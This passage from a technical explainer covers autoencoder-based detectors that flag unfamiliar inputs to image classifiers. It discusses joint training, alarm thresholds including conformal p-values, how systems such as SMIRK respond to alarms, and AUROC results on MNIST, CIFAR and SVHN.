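Learning to copy made the networks slightly less accurate at classifying. Out of 10,000 digits, the separate classifier got 119 wrong and the three mixed networks got 212, 157 and 148 wrong. The network that gave copying the most weight made the most mistakes. Bui and Marks trained one network per weighting, so the difference between 119 and 148 could be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain the difference between 119 and 212.

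The clear gain was speed:

| | Separate networks | Shared, mixed weightings | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, GPU | 638 s | 553–567 s | 11–13% |
| Training, CPU | 2,409 s | 1,707–1,747 s | 27–29% |
| Evaluating 20,000 images, GPU | 1.51 s | 0.93–0.97 s | 36–38% |
| Evaluating 20,000 images, CPU | 20.9 s | 15.0–15.1 s | 28% |

The times for the separate arrangement presumably cover both networks. The saving from sharing is expected, since the encoder runs once per image instead of twice. On the CPU it is about 0.3 milliseconds per image, which could matter on a small device or with a much larger encoder. The comparison of training times assumes that both networks are trained from scratch. If the classifier already exists, adding a separate watchdog requires training only the autoencoder, while joint training requires training the classifier again. On this evidence, an engineer with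 enough computing power to run the two networks separately has little reason to share the encoder.

### Why an untrained decoder gives useless scores

The last row of the table on errors and accuracy reverses the order, with higher errors for digits than for clothing. When $w_r = 0$, the reconstruction error has no effect on the loss, so the encoder learns but the decoder's weights stay at their random starting values.

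The errors suggest what such a decoder produces. If its last layer is a sigmoid, small random weights give pixel values near 0.5, so the copy is an almost uniform mid-grey whatever the input. For a collection of 28 by 28 images whose pixels have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the typical error norm against a mid-grey copy is

$$28\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\mu - 0.5)^2}$$

MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, which gives a calculated error of 13.5. Fashion-MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.286 and a standard deviation of 0.353, which gives 11.6. The measured average errors were 13.2 and 11.4, respectively. Digits have the higher error because nearly all their pixels are black or white, as far from mid-grey as possible, while clothing images have many intermediate greys.

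A watchdog with this decoder would flag digits before jackets. Flagging low errors instead of high ones would separate these two collections, but only by how grey the images are, so a black-and-white drawing of a giraffe would pass as a digit.

### One copy for each class

A decoder can be trained without changing the classifier's accuracy. In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel (2019) trained an encoder and label layers as an ordinary classifier, froze both, and then trained a decoder on the encoder's codes. The method is for open-set recognition, in which a system has to label known classes and reject unknown ones.

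Their decoder receives a proposed class along with the code. For each class $j$, small additional networks compute a list of multipliers $\gamma_j$ and a list of shifts $\beta_j$, which turn the code $z$ into

$$z_j = \gamma_j \odot z + \beta_j$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. The training loss has one part for the correct class and one for a wrong class:

$$\alpha\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{match}}\rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x' - \hat{x}_{\text{other}}\rVert_1$$

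The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences, $x'$ is a training image of a different class from $x$, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. The decoder has to reproduce a handwritten 7 when it receives the image's code with the label 7, but if the label is 2, it has to produce an image of something else, which will be a poor copy of the 7.

When a new image arrives, the decoder reconstructs it once for each known class, and the system compares the lowest reconstruction error with the threshold. An image of a 7 should have a low error under the label 7. A jacket fits none of the ten labels, so all ten reconstructions should be poor. The decoder was trained on mismatches between images and labels, using only familiar images.

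Oza and Patel tested the method by treating six classes of each dataset as familiar and the other four as unfamiliar, and averaged the results over five random choices of classes. This is harder than telling digits from clothing. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary classifier's highest softmax probability. The gains were smaller on SVHN (0.922 against 0.886) and on MNIST (0.989 against 0.978), where the softmax score was already close to the maximum of 1. Oza and Patel took the softmax figures from an earlier paper rather than rerunning that method.

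They also tested whether the mismatches helped on photographs of faces, with 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones. A decoder trained only on correct labels got rapidly worse as the number of unknown people grew, while one also trained on wrong labels continued to perform fairly well. The two versions had thresholds set in different ways, so the mismatches may not explain all of the difference. The method takes longer as the number of classes grows, because the decoder has to run once per class for every image.

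### Whether copying harms the classifier

Le and colleagues later tested Pomerleau's worry more thoroughly by training pairs of networks that differed only in whether they also had to reproduce their input. They concluded that the extra task "never harms performance". On MNIST, for example, it raised accuracy from 97.3% to 98.0% in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

Their own results include an exception on grey versions of CIFAR-10 images. Networks with small hidden layers classified less accurately when they were also trained to reconstruct their input. They matched networks trained only to classify only when the hidden layer was about half the size of the input, and were about two percentage points more accurate when it was larger. This exception matters most for a watchdog because its bottleneck, such as the 16-number code for digits, is usually far narrower than half the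 input.

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) explain when classification and reconstruction conflict. They solved the joint loss exactly for linear networks, using squared error for both tasks. With no weight on reconstruction, the solution is an ordinary least-squares classifier. As that weight grows, the solution approaches PCA. The best code is the same for every weighting only if the directions in which the images vary most are also the ones that distinguish the classes.

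For images without a background, Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification agree well even when the code is only 20% as large as the input. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes increase the conflict between the two tasks. In one experiment, they filtered photographs from TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, before training a classifier on them. Accuracy was 45% when they kept only the components that vary most, which account for 90% of the pixel variation, and 55% when they kept only the components that vary least, which account for 20%. An encoder that learns to copy photographs therefore uses its limited capacity first on the components that help the classifier less. Bui and Marks measured a small loss of accuracy on handwritten digits, which have no background, so their result is probably close to a best case.

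Yoshihashi and colleagues avoided much of the conflict by moving the bottleneck into side branches. Their classifier keeps its full width, and narrow branches at several depths compress its features into codes of 32 numbers, from which a decoder rebuilds the image. Training their plain network to reconstruct images as well as classify them changed its accuracy from 99.1% to 99.2% on MNIST, from 94.3% to 94.5% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10.

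Their decoder runs only during training. The alarm depends on how far an image's label scores and side codes lie from the average for each class. With MNIST as the familiar data and characters from other alphabets as the unfamiliar data, this raised the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.793. The F1 score combines missed and mistaken identifications into a number between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, adding the reconstruction loss without using the side codes in the alarm did not improve results.

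### Newer designs

Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, returned to a single code for both classifying images and flagging unfamiliar ones. Their network assigns an image to the class whose learned centre is nearest to the image's code. To flag unfamiliar images, it combines a distance-based score with a perceptual reconstruction error. With MNIST as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.999 for similar unfamiliar images and 1.000 for dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, however, the network labelled only 48.8% of familiar images correctly, compared with 71.7% to 80.5% for the other methods tested. They suggest that the two tasks "may impair each other" when they share a code.

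The same design did much better on pictures from a camera on a commuter train, where the only classes were trains and people. There the researchers could raise the reconstruction weight from 1 to 100 and improve detection without lowering accuracy. The AUROC reached 0.888. They attribute this result to the similarity of the pictures, which showed trains and people from the same angles with little variation in weather or lighting.

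Other researchers try to keep the background out of the reconstruction task. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) argues that reconstructing background pixels helps neither to label known classes nor to reject unknown ones, and reconstructs the classifier's internal features instead of the image. Li, Huang and Guan (2026), in *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection*, still reconstruct the image, but use a map of the regions that most influenced the label to separate the object from its background. They then train the network to reconstruct the object well and the background badly. As in the design by Yoshihashi and colleagues, reconstruction is used only during training, and the network flags unfamiliar inputs using the highest softmax probability.

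Adding the reconstruction task to the rest of the system brought a modest benefit. With bird species as the familiar classes and a false alarm rate of 5%, it raised the detection rate for aircraft, cars and butterflies from 78.3% to 81.4%. For unfamiliar bird species, the detection rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.3%, and the AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.793.

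## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to alarms

The Baylor papers used fixed alarm thresholds such as 5 and 6.5. A more common method is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold accordingly.

The engineer sets aside familiar images that neither network trained on, runs them through the autoencoder and sorts the errors. With 10,000 validation images and a tolerable false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest error, so that 100 of the images would raise an alarm. The true rate probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, because chance affects which images are in the validation set. With only 100 validation images, the threshold would depend on the single image with the highest error.

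The tolerable false alarm rate depends on how many inputs arrive. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 1% rate means 360 false alarms an hour. At a clinic that takes 200 scans a day, the same rate means two false alarms a day.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Take again the watchdog that flags 93% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it raises 93 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8.5% of its alarms are right. The same two rates give very different results when unfamiliar inputs are more or less common:

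| Unfamiliar inputs per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 93 | 999 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A higher threshold may help. If it cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%, then with 100 unfamiliar inputs the watchdog raises 80 true alarms and about 100 false ones. It misses 13 more unfamiliar inputs than the lower threshold but avoids 899 false alarms, so the lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 69 times as harmful as a false alarm.

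According to Seldon's manual page, a good threshold is "often hard" to find. The page suggests using a batch of mixed data in which the engineer knows roughly what share is normal. If 95% is normal, the threshold can be set to flag 5% of the batch. This makes the number of false alarms equal the number of misses, which is sensible only if the two errors are about equally harmful. The method also requires some unfamiliar data and a good guess at its share of the batch.

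### Fitting a curve to familiar errors

Ten thousand validation images can't show directly which error only one familiar image in 100,000 would exceed. A curve fitted to the errors can give an estimate. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this method in SelfOracle, a watchdog for simulated self-driving cars. They assumed that the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution, and modelled the mean squared error $s$ of a whole image with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers:

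$$f(s) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\, s^{a-1} e^{-bs}$$

The program chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the familiar errors as closely as possible, and $\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If $F(s)$ is the probability of an error up to $s$, the threshold for a false alarm rate $\varepsilon$ is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

In one example, $a$ was 15 and $b$ was 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.065 for a 1% false alarm rate and 0.076 for 0.1%. At lower false alarm rates, the threshold depends more on the curve being accurate in a range where there are few reconstruction errors to check it against.

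The researchers drove ten laps on each of three simulated tracks to train the networks. Three driving networks then steered the car in 72 test runs, some in the training conditions and others in darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. A variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a range of likely codes instead of a single one, had the highest detection rate at the 5% setting.

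| Chosen false alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms in training conditions | False alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The detailed results show that the 77% belongs to the 5% setting, although the paper's introduction pairs it with a false alarm rate of 1%. Stocco and colleagues take the low false alarm rates in training conditions to confirm that the gamma curve fits. The comparison is loose, because the curve describes single images and the measured rates are for three-second windows.

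At the 5% setting, only 28% of the alarms in changed conditions came before a crash or road departure. The rest count as false alarms, even if the car was driving through heavy rain that was absent from the training data. Many of them would be correct for a watchdog meant to flag unfamiliar inputs.

Another of their autoencoders ranked the windows fairly well by error, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its fitted thresholds were too high for it to be useful. It predicted only 19 of the 526 events at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting.

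### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods control the false alarm rate without assuming any shape for the distribution of errors. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard version. The engineer keeps $n$ familiar images for calibration and compares each new input's error with theirs:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration errors at least as high as the new one}}{n + 1}$$

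If 49 of 9,999 calibration images have errors at least as high as a new image's, its p-value is 50/10,000, or 0.005. A watchdog with a 1% limit raises an alarm, because 0.005 is below 0.01.

The guarantee comes from the ranks of the errors. If the new image is familiar and exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 10,000 images was equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has a 1% chance of being among the 100 highest.

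That argument works for any score, so it doesn't guarantee that the watchdog will detect unfamiliar inputs. If a random number generator replaced the autoencoder, the false alarm rate would still be 1%, but the watchdog would flag only 1% of unfamiliar inputs.

The false alarm guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Bates and colleagues stress that it holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but an engineer has only one. With 99 calibration images, the fewest that allow any alarm at a 1% limit, about one engineer in seven would have an actual false alarm rate above 2%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees "not strong" for this reason.

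A higher threshold gives a firmer guarantee against false alarms. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within the limit with a stated probability. With 9,999 calibration images, a 1% limit and a probability of 90%, the threshold rises from the 100th-highest reconstruction error to about the 87th-highest.

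Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which tends to be high when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this when the system judges inputs in batches. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the lowest p-values. On average, no more than a share $q$ of the flagged inputs are familiar.

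This protection can make the watchdog very unlikely to raise alarms. For a batch of 100,000 inputs, 9,999 calibration images and a $q$ of 10%, the procedure flags nothing unless about 100 inputs have higher errors than every calibration image.

### Tuning on known threats

An engineer who has some unfamiliar images could use them to set the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested whether this helps against other kinds of input. They built 24 monitors from three image sets, two classifiers per set and four scoring methods. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three changes to the images (brightness, pixelation and blur), and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier misclassify it.

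For every monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four collections of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and the threat itself
- familiar images and the other eight threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

The researchers tuned each threshold with either the F1 score or the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of acceptable inputs that pass. They then tested each threshold on new images of familiar types mixed with the one threat.

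Tuning the threshold on the threat itself worked best. When the threat was unknown, the best method was to tune on familiar images alone and maximize the g-mean. This gave a better g-mean than tuning on the eight other threats to maximize the F1 score, and a similar F1 score. Adding the right threat to those eight made no significant difference, which Dang and colleagues attribute to dilution. They suggest that a narrower group of threats, close to the expected one, might work better, but they did not test this.

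The result doesn't transfer directly to autoencoder watchdogs, because none of the four scoring methods used reconstruction error and the monitors were meant to catch the classifier's mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs. The classifier misclassified some familiar images, so the researchers could tune a threshold on familiar images alone. An engineer building a watchdog can't use familiar images to calculate a detection rate for unfamiliar inputs, and has to choose a false alarm rate instead.

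The g-mean is also a poor guide when bad inputs are rare, because it doesn't account for how common they are. In an example with CIFAR-10 and an adversarial attack, the threshold tuned on familiar images caught 91% of the classifier's mistakes but also rejected 32% of its correct answers. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) leaves to future research how to choose a good threshold without knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

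### A threshold for each class

A single threshold can produce a high false alarm rate in a rare class while the overall rate stays low. For example, a validation set might contain 9,900 healthy scans and 100 that show a known type of lesion. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate flags 100 of these 10,000 scans. If 60 of the flagged scans show the lesion, the watchdog rejects 60% of the lesion scans, even though the classifier was trained to recognize that lesion.

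*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports this problem in tissue images, using Mahalanobis distance instead of reconstruction error as the score. A threshold that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities. The remedy was a separate quantile for each class. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) proposes the same approach for detectors in general, where the classifier's label determines which threshold applies.

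A separate threshold for each class would suit the digit autoencoder that reconstructed 1s much better than 8s. But the classifier's label determines which threshold applies, even for an unfamiliar input, so a jacket labelled 8 would be checked against the lenient threshold for 8s. Each class also needs enough validation images. With 100 lesion scans, a threshold set to flag 1% of them again depends on a single image.

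### Successive video frames

A glint of light can raise the error for one video frame without affecting how the car drives. SelfOracle therefore averages the errors of several recent frames before applying the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.065, familiar frames have errors of 0.04, and SelfOracle averages five frames. One frame with an error of 0.12 raises the average to only 0.056. If fog raises every error to 0.09, the average passes the threshold at the third foggy frame. Averages vary less than single errors, so the engineer should set the threshold using averages from familiar video.

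Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined conformal p-values over time for a simulated emergency braking system. Their variational autoencoder makes several slightly different copies of each frame, and the program gives each copy a p-value. It summarizes them in a number $m_t$ that is large when most of the p-values are small, and keeps a running total:

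$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_{t-1} - \delta)$$

The constant $\delta$ pulls the total back towards zero when the frames are familiar. An alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a limit.

The networks had trained in dry weather and light rain. With ten reconstructions per frame, the watchdog raised an alarm in all 92 test drives with heavier rain and in none of the other 108. In one drive in familiar weather, a speed limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly produced small p-values, but they rose again after the car passed it.

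The conformal guarantee does not cover these alarms. Ten copies of one difficult frame are likely to all have small p-values, and Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\delta$ and the limit by trial and error. Successive frames are also not exchangeable, because they resemble each other, so calibration images should come from many different drives.

Combining frames also delays the alarm. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, warn that a car keeps moving before an error is detected and may no longer be able to stop in time. In the braking tests the average delay was about 19 frames, or 0.93 seconds, during which a car at 95 kilometres an hour travels about 25 metres.

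### When the camera or the population changes

A threshold is valid only while familiar inputs resemble the validation images. A new camera with a softer lens, or a clinic that starts to see older patients, can shift all the reconstruction errors. If a watchdog set to flag 1% of familiar inputs usually flags about 100 of 10,000 inputs a day and then flags 300, someone should look at a sample of the flagged inputs. The cause could be a wave of unfamiliar inputs or a change in the familiar ones.

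In the second case, the engineer can collect new familiar images and calculate a new quantile, but should first check the classifier on labelled examples. If the new lens has made the classifier unreliable, the extra alarms are justified, and raising the threshold would only suppress them. If the autoencoder now reconstructs all images poorly, it may need retraining as well.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) show in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that calibrating an alarm for new conditions can take far less data than retraining a network. They simulated an aircraft that used camera images to stay on a runway. Its network had been trained in clear morning weather, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs in which rain started. They calibrated an alarm with trial runs in new conditions, using orders of magnitude fewer samples than were used to train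 the network. The trials have to include examples of the network failing, so the method works only for changes that an engineer can anticipate.

People's responses to alarms can also be used to keep the threshold up to date. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system in which a person labels every flagged input and a small random sample of the accepted ones. The sample is needed to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the watchdog missed. If the person checks 2% of accepted inputs, each unfamiliar one they find represents about 50 that were accepted. The system then adjusts the threshold to limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that are accepted, which the paper calls the false positive rate.

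*ASAT* (2025) adjusts both the scoring method and the threshold. It assumes that the human labels are correct, and leaves to future work how to detect a change in the data and start again.

### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to discard the label and give no answer. This suits a program that sorts holiday photographs, but in many systems giving no answer has consequences of its own.

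*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When the pedestrian detector reports a person in the car's path, an autoencoder from Seldon's library checks the image. If it raises an alarm, the car does not brake. This is meant to prevent sudden braking for objects such as cones and pyramids. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so the engineers turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

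On independent test images of objects within 80 metres, the watchdog reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all the additional misses were of the only man in those images, a construction worker. The training images showed people in casual and business clothes, so he was probably unfamiliar to the autoencoder. The watchdog correctly flagged the images as unusual, but discarding the detections was the wrong response because the detector had recognized him.

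The system still met its limit on missed pedestrians. It started to brake in all 25 simulated encounters, though two began too close for it to avoid a collision.

SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single alarm rules out braking for that object from then on. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 frames would be 26%. The true figure would probably be lower because real frames resemble each other. Still, the rule increases the effect of isolated errors, which averaging would reduce.

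Another response is to pass the decision to a person. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier plan for SMIRK in which an alarm would ask the driver to take over. A radiologist can look at a flagged scan later the same day, but a driver may have only seconds. If 999 of 1,092 alarms are false, a reviewer may start to dismiss them without looking.

A machine that can't wait for a person to respond to an alarm needs a safe fallback action. Sinha and colleagues point out that this action can create new dangers. For example, a drone that lands immediately when its camera becomes unreliable may come down in a tree or on a road. Their controller therefore adjusts the normal route slightly in advance, so that the drone can always reach a safe landing place without the network that interprets its camera images.

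Whatever the immediate response, the system can save flagged inputs for later training, but a person should label them first. An autoencoder that trains automatically on everything it flags will learn to reconstruct the inputs it should catch. After any retraining, the old threshold no longer applies.

### Screening first or running both networks at once

The watchdog can check inputs before they reach the classifier. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that discard abnormal images this way. Skipping the classifier for flagged images saves little computation if the watchdog flags only 1% of images, and every accepted image has to wait for the check.

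Running both networks at once shortens the wait, if the computer has the capacity. In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking system, the network that estimated distance took about 4 milliseconds per frame and the autoencoder took 37, so running them in parallel would take about 37 milliseconds instead of 41. The system could also act on the distance estimate after 4 milliseconds and make a correction if an alarm followed. That is reasonable for gentle braking, which the car can reverse, but not for an action it can't undo.

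SMIRK runs the autoencoder only after the detector has found a pedestrian, which is the opposite order to screening. This saves computation when most images show an empty road. If each class has its own threshold, the watchdog also has to wait for the classifier's label before it can apply the right threshold, although the autoencoder can calculate its error in the meantime.

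## Testing the watchdog on images from other datasets

The standard test of a watchdog uses two image collections. Engineers train the classifier and the watchdog on one, then mix test images from that collection with images from the other. They run the classifier on this mixture with and without the watchdog, and also on the familiar test images alone as a baseline.

### Digits and clothing

In 2020, Bui and Marks ran this test on their digit networks with three evaluation sets: 10,000 new digits, 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and all 20,000 together.

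One ROC curve shows how well reconstruction error separates digits from clothing as the threshold changes. Three more show how the classifier performs on digits without the watchdog, on a mixture of digits and clothing without it, and on the same mixture with it. Adding the watchdog made the mixture's curve steeper. Bui and Marks don't report the area under any of the curves or a detection rate at any threshold, so readers can't compare their result numerically with later ones.

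Anyone who recalculates the curves should first correct the paper's two swapped definitions, which describe a false negative as a clothing image above the threshold and a true negative as a digit above it. With an accepted input as the positive outcome, the correct versions are:

| | Error below the threshold | Error above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | True positive | False negative |
| Clothing | False positive | True negative |

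The mistake would greatly change the calculated rates. Suppose a threshold accepts 9,900 of 10,000 digits and 653 of 10,000 clothing images. The true positive rate is 9,900 / 10,000, or 99%, and the false positive rate is 653 / 10,000, or 6.5%. With the printed definitions, they would be 9,900 / (9,900 + 9,347), or 51%, and 653 / (653 + 100), or 87%, which would make a good watchdog look worse than guessing. The published curves are steep, so they presumably use the correct definitions. If "positive" means an alarm rather than an acceptance, the same watchdog has a detection rate of 93.5% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

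How much a watchdog appears to help also depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test mixture. Suppose the classifier labels 99% of digits correctly, both among those the watchdog accepts and among those it rejects. If half the images are clothing, the unguarded classifier is right 49.5% of the time. With the watchdog above, 92.9% of the labels the system gives out are right. If only 1% of the images are clothing, the same watchdog raises the figure from 98.0% to 98.9%. The guarded and unguarded curves are therefore a poor guide to a watchdog's value unless the test mixture resembles the inputs the system will receive.

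### Traffic signs and photographs

In 2021, Bui and colleagues moved to colour images, testing their traffic-sign networks on 12,600 new signs, 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from CIFAR-100. Without the watchdog, the classifier's accuracy on this mixture was about 33%, which they say is expected when a third of the images are signs. Signs make up 38.7% of the mixture, however. If the 33% is exact, the classifier must have mislabelled about one sign in seven.

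The watchdog compared each image with its copy using SSIM. Four example signs scored 0.93, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.89, and four CIFAR photographs scored 0.75, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.83. Bui and colleagues considered any cut-off between 0.83 and 0.87 suitable and chose 0.85. At that cut-off, one photograph, which scored 0.8624, would pass as a traffic sign. A cut-off of 0.87 would have sorted all eight examples correctly, while 0.83 would have let two photographs through.

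Eight images are too few to judge a cut-off by. In the paper's final result, the guarded classifier did much better than the unguarded one, but by then the watchdog included a second network that checked the images the autoencoder had accepted, so the result doesn't show how well the cut-off works on its own. The paper includes a separate ROC curve for the autoencoder, but again doesn't report the area under it.

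The photographs are also an easy test. The test included no foreign road signs, parts of advertisements or signs covered in stickers, which a car's classifier is much more likely to receive than a picture of a frog.

### Swapping the two collections

A watchdog that separates two collections can fail when they change places. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, tested two pairs in both directions. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, and Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, ran some of the same tests on ordinary autoencoders while developing other methods. These are the AUROCs:

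| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Yong | Graham | Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.999 | – | close to 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 0.978 | 0.750 | – |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.972 | 0.994 | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.175 |

The pattern reverses completely in the last row. An autoencoder trained on photographs of animals and vehicles nearly always copies a house number more accurately than a new photograph of an animal or vehicle. Yong and colleagues inspected the copies and found that the network reproduced house numbers almost perfectly. A threshold that flags a few percent of the familiar photographs will therefore flag hardly any house numbers.

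Yoon and colleagues also tested their watchdog on random noise and on images of a single uniform grey. The AUROC was 1.0 for the noise and 0.006 for the grey images. Flagging low errors instead of high ones could therefore catch house numbers and grey images, but it would miss all the noise. Graham and colleagues found that unfamiliar images also tended to have lower errors than familiar ones for an autoencoder trained on photographs of celebrities. Its AUROC was 0.027 on house numbers and 0.421 on CIFAR-10.

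The two results for clothing and digits, 0.978 and 0.750, are hard to reconcile. The researchers used different layers and trained for different lengths of time, and either difference could explain the gap. Graham and colleagues say that reconstruction-based methods usually need their bottleneck tuned to each pair of datasets, which is a reason to distrust any single figure.

The choice of error measure can matter even more. When Yong and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy in the clothing autoencoder, its AUROC on digits fell from 0.978 to 0.230. The cross-entropy of a pixel $x$ and its copy $\hat{x}$ is

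$$-x \log \hat{x} - (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x})$$

Even when a pixel is copied perfectly, its reconstruction error is 0.69 if it is mid-grey and zero if it is black or white. Images of clothing have many grey pixels and images of digits have few, so a garment can have a high error even if the copy is flawless.

When digits are the familiar set, the same fault makes the two sets easier to separate because it raises the errors on clothing relative to those on digits. The cross-entropy autoencoder had an AUROC of 1.00 in this case. An engineer who ran only this test would have seen a perfect result, even though the score partly measures how grey an image is.

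### Leaving out a digit

A stricter test uses familiar and unfamiliar images from the same collection. All MNIST digits have the same size and background and were prepared in the same way, so the watchdog has to distinguish them by shape.

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), Denouden, Salay and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a single digit and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. Yoon and colleagues trained on nine digits and tested on the tenth. The table gives the AUROC of the reconstruction error in each experiment.

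| Digit | As the only familiar digit (Denouden) | As the only unfamiliar digit (Yoon) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.734 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.661 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.755 |
| 6 | 0.945 | 0.844 |
| 7 | 0.932 | 0.542 |
| 8 | 0.778 | 0.902 |
| 9 | 0.916 | 0.537 |
| Average | 0.917 | 0.677 |

The watchdog works best when 1 is the only familiar digit, because a network trained only on 1s can't reproduce an 8. An unfamiliar 1 is hard to flag, because a network trained on the other nine digits copies it better than most of the digits it was trained on. The 8 shows the opposite pattern, as the hardest familiar digit and the easiest unfamiliar one. As with photographs and house numbers, the watchdog does well when the unfamiliar images are harder to copy than the familiar ones. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network can also assemble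 a missing digit from parts of others. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks like a 9.

The table's results for single familiar digits are optimistic because Denouden and colleagues trained networks with ten bottleneck widths for each digit, and the table gives the width that did best on the test. For the digit 2, a width of 4 gave the best AUROC, 0.900, while a width of 64 gave 0.696.

Even the best network for 8s would be useless in practice, because with the threshold set to flag 95% of the other digits, it also flagged 99.8% of the 8s. Denouden and colleagues don't state which outcome they count as positive for this figure, but their precision figures make sense only if an alarm counts as positive.

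Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, a replication in which they rebuilt an autoencoder that Bouman and Heskes had trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. With a bottleneck of only two numbers, its AUROC was 0.866 when the other seven digits were the unfamiliar inputs. Widening the bottleneck to nine numbers raised the AUROC to 0.893, but 1s still had low reconstruction errors.

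### Leaving out classes of photographs

Photographs are harder still. In the usual one-class test on CIFAR-10, the researcher trains on one class, such as horses, treats the other nine as unfamiliar, and averages the results over all ten choices of familiar class. Yamaç and colleagues report these average AUROCs:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.583 |
| Memory autoencoder | 0.585 |
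| Best earlier method in the comparison | 0.696 |
| Best new method | 0.717 |

The memory autoencoder builds its copies from stored examples of normal codes, which is meant to keep it from copying anything else, but it scores 0.585, little better than guessing. The best new method trains the network not to reproduce altered versions of its training images, and it scores 0.717. An engineer with no unfamiliar images may get a lower score, because Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set that included such images to choose which version of each network to keep.

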